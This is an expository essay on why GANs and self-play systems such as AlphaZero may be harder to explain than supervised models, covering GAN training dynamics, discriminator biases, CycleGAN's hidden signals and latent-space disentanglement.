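# Why systems trained by adversarial methods or self-play are harder to explain than supervised models

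## What explanations of supervised models rely on, and how adversarial and self-play training differ

Supervised learning is the standard way to teach a neural network to classify or predict things. People collect a fixed set of examples, label each with the right answer, and adjust the network until its outputs match those answers. Two other training methods work without a supplied answer for each example. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into samples such as images, and a discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. In self-play, a system learns from games against current or past copies of itself. The best-known self-play system is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go given only the rules.

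Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do, suspect that systems trained by adversarial methods or self-play are harder to explain than supervised models. An explanation here is an account of why a model gave an output, or of what its parts compute, that a person can use and check. The suspicion is reasonable, but it combines several difficulties, some of which have little to do with competition or self-play. One way to separate them is to start with a model that anyone can explain and look at what makes it easy to explain.

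### A model that anyone can explain

Suppose a bank fits a small classifier to old loan applications, each of which a loan officer approved or refused. The classifier takes two inputs, the applicant's income a and existing debt b, both in some convenient unit, and computes

score = −1.0 + 2.0a − 1.5b

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of approval. For an applicant with a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, income contributes 2.4 and debt contributes −0.6. Adding the constant −1.0 gives a score of 0.8 and a probability of about 0.69. The model favours this applicant because income outweighs debt. A reader can quickly check this explanation by setting each input to zero in turn. The probability drops to about 0.17 without income and rises to about 0.80 without debt.

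Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, count linear models with few inputs among the small group that people can understand completely just by looking at them. Simple arithmetic is part of the reason, but the explanation also leans on five supports that are easy to overlook:

1. The inputs have known meanings. "Income" meant something before training began, so "income contributed 2.4" already tells the applicant something.
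2. People set the target. Loan officers decided what approval was, and there is no mystery about what the output stands for.
3. The training set is fixed. Anyone can go back to the same applications, delete one, refit the model and see how far the weights move.
4. A person can judge the output alone. An officer who reads one application can decide whether approval was sensible, without knowing what some other model would do next.
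5. There is a known right answer to test the explanation against. The weights are the model, so an explanation that credits the approval to debt is wrong, and demonstrably so.

Deep supervised networks already lack some of the features that explanations rely on. An image classifier takes pixels as input, and the brightness of one pixel isn't meaningful in the way that income is. People still set the target, but that doesn't fully determine how the network reaches it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The parts of such a network don't each have a single meaning either, because single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature (researchers call these neurons polysemantic).

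The support that is weakened most is a known right answer to test explanations against. People can label a photograph "elephant", but, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody can label it with the true reason for a network's decision. Researchers have had to create cases where they know the reason in advance. One group pasted objects at random into pictures of scenes, so that it controlled the relative importance of object and scene. Another planted a trigger, such as a yellow square in a corner, that alone determined the class, and tested whether explanation methods pointed to it. A cruder check is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Several methods for making saliency maps, which show which parts of an input most affect an output, still highlighted the important regions of the image when the network's top layers had random weights.

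The fair baseline for GANs and self-play is therefore a deep supervised network rather than the loan classifier. Such a network has a target set by people, a fixed training set and outputs that people can judge, but its inputs are only loosely meaningful and its explanations are hard to verify.

### One round of GAN training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method as a two-player game. The generator G takes a latent code z, which is a list of random numbers, and returns a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns D(x), the probability that x came from the real data. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

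min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second is over latent codes. V is high when the discriminator gives real samples high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it.

Each round of training has two steps. First, the training program draws a batch of latent codes and a batch of real examples, runs the codes through the generator, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise V. Then it draws new latent codes, holds the discriminator fixed, and adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to lower the second term. Early in training, the discriminator gives generated samples scores so close to zero that the second term is nearly flat and provides almost no gradient for the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore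 suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but a much stronger gradient.

The real examples appear only in the first term of the objective, which does not involve the generator. Real photographs therefore influence the generator only through the discriminator, whose score passes back through the generated image to the generator's parameters. The discriminator is an ordinary classifier with the labels "real" and "generated", and Goodfellow and colleagues note that its objective is the usual one for fitting such a classifier. It resembles the loan model, except that half of its examples come from a network that changes every round.

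Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where the game ends if the networks have unlimited capacity. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples. If some type of image is three times as common among the real samples as among the generated ones, D gives it 0.75. At the equilibrium, where neither network can gain by changing only its own strategy, the two densities match and D outputs ½ for everything. Real training is often too unstable to arrive there. But the ideal case has an awkward consequence: the network that supplied all of the generator's feedback ends up with a constant output, and a constant explains nothing about why the generator makes the images it makes.

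### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has one network, which improves by copying the results of its own search, and no opponent network with a different objective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a number v that predicts the game's result. These outputs are often described as coming from a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero both come from the same network.

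Before each move the program runs a tree search, which means that it explores possible continuations. The version it uses, Monte Carlo tree search, favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values and that it has not yet tried often. In training it ran 800 simulated continuations per move. The share of visits that each candidate move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from π, for both sides, until the game is over and the rules assign a result r of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

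loss = (r − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities p towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the parameters small. If 600 of the 800 simulations went through one move and 200 through another, the policy's targets for that position are 0.75 and 0.25, regardless of the network's move probabilities before the search. If the side to move went on to win, the value's target is +1, even if the position was lost and the opponent blundered. The updated network then plays the next games, its search starts from better move probabilities, and the targets shift again.

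The full chess run produced 44 million games. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) retrained the system to study it, and their training data changed quickly. Training positions came from a buffer that held only the latest million, and a newer network took over the playing every 1,000 training steps. In 80% of the games, a side resigned once the network put its expected score at 5% or less, so the results that the value network learned from in those games depended partly on its own estimates.

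### Asking an image and a chess move the loan question

When a GAN generates a picture of a man with glasses, we can compute how strongly each number in the latent code affects the pixels around his eyes, much as we could compute each input's contribution in the loan model. But the numbers in the code don't have names like "income". "Number seventeen contributed 2.4" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the man has glasses. Li and colleagues observe that work on interpreting GANs has mostly been a search for directions in the generator's internal numbers that do mean something, presumably for this reason.

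The target doesn't help explain the image either, because nobody specified that this code should produce glasses. The generator was trained on scores from a discriminator that has since changed many times. The training photographs are a fixed set, unlike AlphaZero's games, but any one of them could influence the image of the man with glasses only through the discriminator's discarded versions.

The output alone can be only partly judged. Anyone can see whether the man in the picture looks real, but there is no right man for that code to compare him with. One convincing face is also no evidence that the generator can produce the full variety of faces. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a failure in which many different codes collapse to the same output, which can't be detected from a single sample. They also list as a disadvantage that a GAN gives no explicit probability for what it generates,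 so the picture comes with no number like the loan model's 0.69.

AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play, has meaningful inputs. Its chess network takes 119 eight-by-eight grids, which record where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions, along with castling rights, repetitions and move counts. A knight on f3 is at least as meaningful as an income of 1.2, so a player can read a saliency map over a chessboard. Self-play therefore leaves the inputs meaningful, and adversarial training takes that meaning away only for the GAN's generator.

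No person marked the knight move as good, although people wrote the rules that define a win. The training target for the position was a set of visit counts from a search by an earlier network, and it is long gone from the buffer. The move is also hard for a person to judge by itself, because its merit depends on the replies to it and the replies to those. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain-Level Explainability* that this difficulty undermines one premise of explanation methods for game-playing systems, namely that an expert looking at the explanation already knows the right action. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the experts and helped AlphaGo win the game.

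Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, scored a position in 2016. It multiplied handcrafted features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, by tuned weights and added the results. This is the loan classifier with more terms, and a user could read off how much king safety mattered. AlphaZero replaced the sum with a deep network, so there was no longer a known right answer to test an explanation against. Stockfish's moves were still hard to explain, even with a readable evaluation, because it chose them by searching about 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. Some of the difficulty of explaining a strong chess move therefore comes from search and existed before self-play.

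### The tools

Methods for explaining adversarial and self-play systems rely to different degrees on the features that make supervised models easier to explain. A saliency map requires inputs that a person can read. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were removed. It requires a fixed training set because its formula assumes parameters that minimise the average loss over a definite list of examples. Neither a GAN's discriminator nor AlphaZero trains on such a list.

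Other tools examine the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to each other. A concept is a property that people can name or learn, such as a tree in an image or king safety in chess. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as a function from the input to a number, for instance 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from the activations. Each layer of their AlphaZero network has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to find patterns by luck, so they ran the same probes on the raw board and on random targets as controls. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation switches an activation off, and activation patching replaces it with the activation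 from a different input. Because patching tests the effect of a change, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) lists it among the causal methods.

Probes and interventions both require researchers to choose where to look. With sparse autoencoders and transcoders, researchers try to use the network's own structure to guide that choice. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes both as replacement networks with far more features than the original layer has dimensions, trained with a penalty so that only a few features are active for any given input. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in terms of these features, giving a view of what the layer represents, while a transcoder rewrites the layer's computation, giving a view of how the layer transforms its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a transcoder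 can predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism, so an explanation built on it may fail on unfamiliar data.

Another question for these tools is whether game-playing networks contain look-ahead, the internal use of future moves to choose the current one. Look-ahead is separate from the tree search outside the network, where a program records every line it examines.

### Who says these systems are harder, and compared with what

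Direct claims that systems trained by adversarial methods or self-play are harder to explain are fairly uncommon, and they rest more on argument than measurement. Andrulis and colleagues call superhuman strategies "non-intuitive and difficult to explain" compared with other AI systems, but theirs is a position paper with no experiment. The reasons they give are hidden information, delayed rewards, enormous numbers of possible actions, and opponents and collaborators whose actions depend on each other. These are features of strategic games and of reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, so a system trained without self-play would face most of them too.

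For GANs, *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) described visualisation and understanding as "largely missing", but also presented a framework that had begun to provide both. In *Current status, application, and challenges of the interpretability of generative adversarial network*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) single out the mutual learning between the two networks as what users and developers want explained. Their abstract reports no measured comparison with supervised models.

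McGrath and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to be tested, that supervised classifiers may have been partly readable because people supplied both the training data and the categories. The networks that researchers had explained successfully were also simpler and did not outperform humans. AlphaZero learns without human data and plays better than humans, so it is a good test of whether readable concepts depend on human data or on performance that doesn't exceed ours. But because AlphaZero differs in both ways at once, a failure to find readable concepts would be hard to attribute to either one.

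The same problem affects almost any casual comparison. AlphaZero's network has twenty blocks of layers and the loan classifier has three weights, so a good part of the difference between them is size. A GAN outputs images, but so does a supervised network that removes noise from photographs, and it is hard to explain why a region of the image looks as it does in either case. Late, sparse rewards also occur without an opponent, as when a robot learns to walk by trial and error. To attribute a difficulty to adversarial training or self-play, one needs a supervised model of similar size, trained on the same task, that does not have that difficulty.

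An experiment on image networks shows that such matching is useful, but also that factors other than adversarial training or self-play can change the result. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where each internal unit was most active with regions that people had labelled for about 1,200 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was large enough, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. The experiment kept the architecture roughly constant and changed the training task. Networks that learned from human labels developed many object detectors. Self-supervised networks, whose training answers come from the data itself (restoring the colours of a grey photograph, or solving a jigsaw made from one), developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. None of these networks had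 an adversary or played a game. If a GAN or a self-play system has fewer readable units than a classifier, the lack of human labels may therefore be enough to explain the difference.

Bau and colleagues found that factors other than the training method also affected the number of detectors. Deeper architectures had more of them, so size alone does not seem to make networks opaque. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, considerably reduced the number, and AlphaZero's network uses it in every block. When they rotated a layer, so that each unit became a mixture of the old ones, the number of distinct concepts the units detected fell by 80%, although the network classified exactly as well as before. A poor score on this measure can therefore mean that concepts are spread across units rather than absent. It can also mean that the units track something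 missing from the list of labels, which seems plausible for a system that was never exposed to human categories.

Go is a natural place to start a matched comparison because, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned from databases of games and AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play. The distinction is less clear in chess. Much recent interpretability work uses networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the project used supervised imitation to train the strongest of its networks that play without search, fitting them to visit counts and results from existing self-play games. These are supervised models by the usual definition, since every training position came with an answer, even though no person provided it. Findings about them are evidence about what self-play games contain, but weaker evidence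 about what happens to a network whose own play keeps changing the data it learns from.

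## A generator judged by a network that keeps changing

When a supervised model's loss falls, its outputs have moved closer to answers that people supplied. A generator's loss is harder to interpret because it depends on the scores of a discriminator that changes every round. It can fall because the images got better or because the discriminator got worse, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

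### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the discriminator did its job perfectly. Goodfellow and colleagues work out what it would output by holding the generator fixed and taking one image x at a time. Real examples have density p_data(x) at that image and generated ones have density p_g(x), so the part of the objective that depends on D(x) is

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

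At the maximum the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means that p_data(x) / D(x) = p_g(x) / (1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the formula quoted earlier:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This score compares the data with the current generator rather than measuring realism. An image that is rare in the data gets a high score if it is even rarer among the generated samples. The objective does not constrain the score for images that neither source produces.

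At equilibrium, the generator's distribution p_g equals the data distribution p_data, and the discriminator scores every sample ½, so the score doesn't show how training went. The discriminator may have caught bad teeth early on and mismatched earrings later, but once the generator gets both right, neither affects the score. A second generator that learned to get earrings right before teeth would end up with the same constant discriminator.

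Substituting the formula into the objective gives −log 4, about −1.39, plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. With a perfect discriminator, the loss would therefore measure the generator's overall distance from the data, although it wouldn't identify which features the generator had learned. In practice, training the discriminator to its optimum in every round takes too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so Goodfellow and colleagues updated it once per generator update. When the discriminator isn't optimal, the value can be a very poor measure of that distance. For example, a discriminator that outputs ½ for everything produces −1.39 against any generator, including one that makes pure noise.

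### The smallest game that circles

Training may not reach the equilibrium anyway, and a game with two numbers is enough to show why. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small. The other controls y and tries to make it large. The solution, or equilibrium, is x = y = 0. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so with a step size of 0.1 the simultaneous updates are

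new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

From x = 1 and y = 0, the game goes like this:

| Step | x | y | Product xy | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.37 |

The players circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of exactly 1.01 per step, so the distance, its square root, grows by about 0.5%. One lap takes 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further out. Someone watching only the product would see it return to roughly zero, its value at the solution, about every 16 steps.

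*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces a GAN that is almost exactly this game. Every real example is the number 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ. If the objective is a plain difference of scores, it reduces to the product ψθ. Goodfellow's original loss also produces circling, but with slower growth near the solution (about 0.12% per step at the same step size). Mescheder and colleagues proved that under simultaneous updates the distance from the solution grows from every starting point and at every learning rate. In their runs, alternating the updates, as GAN training usually does, stopped the growth, but θ and ψ continued in stable cycles.

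In this example, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest when the generator's number reaches 0, so it pushes the number out the other side. The slope then reverses and pushes the number back through 0. Nothing flattens the slope near the solution, even if the generator's output already matches the data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs face the same problem when real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, which is probably true of photographs. An earlier convergence proof applies to data that fill the space.

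Their remedy is to penalise the discriminator's squared slope at real images. In the two-number game, a penalty of weight 1 changes the second update to new y = y + 0.1(x − y), and the distance then shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average. They proved a similar result for general GANs, provided that training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) makes the same small example converge with a different penalty, which pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters.

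### Trained GANs that miss the equilibrium

An example with two numbers is much simpler than an image network, so it was unclear whether real GANs also circle. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, using two common losses on toy data, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. At the best point of each run, they calculated how the two networks' updates would change if the parameters moved slightly. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix distinguish attraction towards a point from rotation around it, and rotation was substantial for every combination of loss and dataset.

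Berard and colleagues also found that the generator always ended at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum. Some directions still led downhill, to a lower loss, but the generator's images were good anyway. They compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stood still but stays in the middle if it rotates fast enough. Similarly, when the generator starts to move downhill, the discriminator changes and that direction becomes uphill.

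A fairly basic explanation for a supervised network's parameters is that they roughly minimise a loss that anyone with the training set can recompute. Influence functions also depend on this. The explanation doesn't work for a generator, because its final parameters don't minimise the loss that the final discriminator defines. Explaining them requires considering how the discriminator would have responded to a change in the generator.

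Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested this by freezing the discriminator and observing the result.

Researchers trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the two networks had been at an equilibrium, the extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss, and the images would have stayed at least as good. In all six experiments, the loss, which was the only measure the generator was trained on, dropped quickly while the images got much worse.

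Farnia and Ozdaglar's theoretical results suggest that a GAN may have no equilibrium. Suppose the real data form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, while limits on the generator's weights keep its own standard deviation at 1 or less. The generator's closest match is a narrower bell curve with the same centre. The best discriminator then gives high scores to values far from the centre, because real data fall there more often than generated data. Against that discriminator, the generator can lower its loss by shifting all its output to one side, so the closest match isn't an equilibrium. Many successful GANs limit their generators in comparable ways, but Farnia and Ozdaglar also give a case in which a GAN with a limited generator does have an equilibrium.

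The proximal equilibrium is a proposed looser standard for evaluating a generator after the discriminator has had a chance to adjust a little. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes it as a range of standards, from one where the discriminator stays fixed to one where it responds fully to the generator's move.

### A GAN that trains stably

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that GANs need not be hard to train. Its model, R3GAN, scores each generated image relative to a real one, so the objective depends on the difference D(G(z)) − D(x). Under the original loss, a single boundary can separate all real images from generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving its samples just across that boundary, even if it leaves out whole types of image. Pairing each generated image with a real one removes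 this shortcut. R3GAN also penalises the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images.

Huang and colleagues tested combinations of the two losses and two penalties on a dataset with 1,000 distinct types of image. With the paired loss and both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 types. With the original loss and both penalties, it produced 693. With only the penalty on real images, training diverged under either loss, even though the local convergence proofs cover that case. Those proofs apply only near the equilibrium, so they don't help much early in training, when the networks are far from it.

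The full model also beat StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, on 256-pixel faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Other researchers have since used parts of the method. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to speed up diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) applies both slope penalties.

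R3GAN is good evidence that adversarial training can be stable, which weakens the argument that GANs are hard to explain because they never settle. However, the discriminator doesn't become more informative, as training still aims for one with a constant output on real data. The paired loss uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, and *Adversarial Flow Models* needs an extra penalty to stop the scores from drifting without limit. One picture's score therefore means little by itself. The slope penalties also affect gradient-based saliency maps of the discriminator, because these maps show the slope of its score with respect to the pixels, which training pushes towards zero.

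*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025) proposes stabilising the explanation directly. During training, its method builds a graph of how strongly the generator's channels influence each other and penalises changes in the graph's weights between steps. A stable graph is easier to describe, but the penalty would also preserve an inaccurate one.

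### What discriminators respond to

Researchers can feed images to a trained discriminator, and its scores might show what it was rewarding towards the end of training. The scores may give only a narrow view, however, because discriminators trained with the original loss concentrate on regions where generated samples lie close to real ones and ignore the rest, according to *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

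In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the discriminator of a published StyleGAN3 model to score every face in the model's training set. Brighter and redder images scored higher, and pink hair was common near the top. Raters labelled 74% of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Brightness accounted for only part of the pattern. In a separate set of about 1,000 labelled faces from an image search, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. Hair length made little difference for white and Asian women.

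Grissom and colleagues found that many of the colours the discriminator scored highest were rare in its training data, so the scores don't simply reflect the make-up of those data. They call this pathological. The formula for the best discriminator allows a less strange explanation, since a colour that is rare among real faces scores highly if the generator produces it even less often. Counting such colours in the generator's samples would test this. The scores may also be a poor guide to what the generator usually produces. White men with short hair scored highest, yet earlier work had found that StyleGAN's typical face is a white woman's. The scores all come from a single trained model, so it's unclear how typical they are.

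Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, made small changes to a latent code in ProGAN, an earlier face generator, that left the face looking essentially the same. ProGAN's discriminator is a critic, which gives an unbounded score instead of a probability, and its scores for these faces varied across a large part of their full range. An explanation of why one of these faces scored higher than another would have to refer to differences that people can't see.

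Petzka and colleagues suggest two causes. First, a 1,024-pixel colour image contains about 3.1 million numbers, so even under the usual limit on how steep a critic can be, changing each number by 0.056 can move the score by 100. Second, the critic had trained with a feature that compares images within a batch, which may have weakened the link between an individual image's score and its realism. Averages over many faces can still reveal a real tendency, even where the score of a single face is close to useless. After some further training of both networks, unrealistic faces made up most of the lowest-scoring images out of 20,000 and only a small minority of the highest-scoring ones. When the researchers trained the critic further on its own, it came to give higher scores to bright images and white people, much like the StyleGAN3 discriminator.

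### A hidden signal between two networks

CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of image, provides a clear example of an explanation that would be plausible but wrong. One network turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another turns maps back into photographs. A discriminator for each kind of image pushes the outputs to look real. Another loss term, cycle consistency, rewards the two networks for recovering the original photograph after converting it to a map and back.

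Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that when it converted a photograph to a map and back, it recovered details that weren't visible in the map. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the dots came back exactly in the reconstruction. A street map leaves out roof colours and tree positions, so the visible map can't determine which of many matching photographs to rebuild. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in the apparently plain areas.

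They then tested whether the second network used it. Adding noise of only about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction almost completely, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Smooth noise, which disturbs the visible shapes more than the fine texture, did little damage. They also edited a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how the map changed each time. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees. Someone who explained the reconstruction by the roads and buildings in the map would have missed most of what mattered, but could have found the mistake by making simple changes to the image.

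Supervised networks are sensitive to invisible patterns too. Chu and colleagues connect their finding to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network produce a wrong output. Grissom and colleagues mention these as a known weakness of deep networks in general. Such examples show that an invisible pattern can change a classifier's answer, but they don't by themselves show that the classifier relies on invisible patterns when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

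In CycleGAN, the network that makes maps from photographs learns to add a faint pattern that a second network uses to turn the maps back into photographs. The map-making network received gradients through the second network, so it could learn which faint changes that network responded to, whereas a camera doesn't adjust its photographs to suit a classifier. The second network was also learning. Chu and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a map that would make the second network produce a photograph of their choice, and that change got smaller as training went on.

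Cooperation through the consistency term probably led both networks to pass the information on, while competition with the map discriminator probably led the first network to hide it, since a map with visible roof dots wouldn't look like a map. Chu and colleagues didn't report training the pair without discriminators, which would have tested this. The generator in an ordinary GAN also learns through another network's gradients, so it could exploit faint patterns in the same way, but the discriminator's next update works against any pattern that raised a fake image's score. In CycleGAN, the consistency term instead rewarded the second network for becoming more sensitive to such patterns.

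Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images without an adversary, are a rough comparison. Chu and colleagues cite two studies in which the same kind of attack on these models required visible changes to the input. For CycleGAN, they suggest adding a fourth channel to the map to hold the information that maps normally leave out, so that the first network would no longer have to hide it in the picture.

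## Naming what a generator's inputs and units do

After training, researchers can set the discriminator aside and study the generator alone. The numbers in its latent code and the units inside it are unlabeled, so people have to name what they do and check that the names are accurate.

### Rotating a latent code

Take a generator G with a latent code of only two numbers. Suppose that z₁ happens to control how much a face smiles and z₂ how old it looks. Training draws both numbers independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the density of a pair is proportional to

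exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2)

The probability density of a pair of input values depends only on the pair's distance from the origin, so the distribution of possible codes looks the same after any rotation.

Now build a second generator, G′, which takes a code (w₁, w₂), rotates it by 45° and passes the result to G:

z₁ = 0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂
z₂ = −0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂

G makes the same face from (1, 0) as G′ makes from (0.71, 0.71), and the two codes are equally likely. The same holds for every other face, so both generators produce the same images equally often and no discriminator could tell them apart. But raising w₁ by 1 adds 0.71 to the smile and subtracts 0.71 from the age. "Smile" correctly names the first number in G's code but neither number in G′'s.

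G′ can include the rotation without an extra layer, because a generator's first step is usually to multiply the code by a matrix of weights, and a different matrix can include the rotation. The GAN loss is identical for both versions, so training doesn't favor the readable one. The loan classifier could also take rotated mixtures of income and debt and give the same probabilities with adjusted weights. Nobody would build it that way, because applicants' data already lists income and debt separately.

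Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as age, changes only one number in it. For any code z that has a probability density and two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many reversible functions f that leave the distribution of codes unchanged but make each coordinate of f(z) depend on all the coordinates of z almost everywhere. This includes codes spread evenly over a square, where a 45° rotation would fail because it moves the corners. A method that uses only the images can't distinguish z from f(z), and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that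 the result holds even with infinitely many samples, so more data would not help.

The theorem doesn't involve a discriminator, so it applies to any generator that learns from unlabelled samples. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six versions of the variational autoencoder designed to encourage disentanglement, one of which uses an adversarially trained penalty. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The lack of meaning in a GAN's code therefore seems to come from missing labels rather than from the competition between networks.

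The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real images and architectures may have structure that favours some codes over others. The theorem also doesn't rule out meaningful directions. In G′'s code, the smile still lies along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

### Finding directions with labels

If people can label the images, finding that diagonal is fairly easy. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduces InterFaceGAN for this purpose. The method generates faces from random codes, scores each face for an attribute such as smiling, and keeps the codes with clear scores. It then uses a linear support vector machine to fit a flat boundary between the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the smile direction. For G′, the boundary would be the line w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the perpendicular would be the diagonal.

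The study tested this on ProGAN with pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. Every boundary correctly classified more than 95% of 6,000 clear cases and more than 75% of 480,000 random codes. A longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), describes the clear cases as evenly split, so guessing would have scored 50%. The 75% is harder to interpret because, if few random faces wear glasses, a boundary that put every face on the "no glasses" side would also score well.

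Even when a boundary separates young faces from old ones accurately, moving across it may change more than age. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, a step towards "old" may add glasses. Researchers can subtract the part of the age direction that overlaps with the glasses direction, but only if they have thought to label glasses. People supply the names, and the method attaches them to directions in the code after training.

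### Finding directions without labels

Other methods find directions first and name them later. GANSpace, as Zhang and Schomaker (2022) describe it in *OptGAN*, uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Raw Gaussian codes vary equally in every direction, so the analysis only works on vectors that the generator has already begun to transform.

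SeFa works directly from the generator's weights. If the first layer multiplies the code by a matrix A, a step n in the code changes the layer's output by An. SeFa chooses the steps of length 1 that change the output most, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. If G's first layer triples the smile number and leaves the age number unchanged, SeFa picks the smile direction first. In G′ the matrix includes the rotation, so SeFa picks the diagonal, which is again the smile direction. The weights can therefore single out a direction even though the distribution of codes can't.

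Principal component analysis gives the same ranking here, because the smile output has a variance of 9 and the age output a variance of 1. Zhang and Schomaker state that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary principal component analysis typically give almost identical directions when GANSpace has enough samples. Agreement between these methods is therefore poor evidence that a direction is meaningful. A large response in the first layer also doesn't mean that people would have a word for the change in the image.

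Zhang and Schomaker argue that directions for different properties should be fully independent, not just uncorrelated. They apply independent component analysis to the first layer's weights in DiverGAN, which generates images from text. They then keep the description fixed, move the latent code back and forth along the resulting directions, and show how the generated birds and faces change. The text input has a known meaning, but its effect is also hard to explain, because the image did not always change smoothly when they moved gradually from one keyword to a contrasting one.

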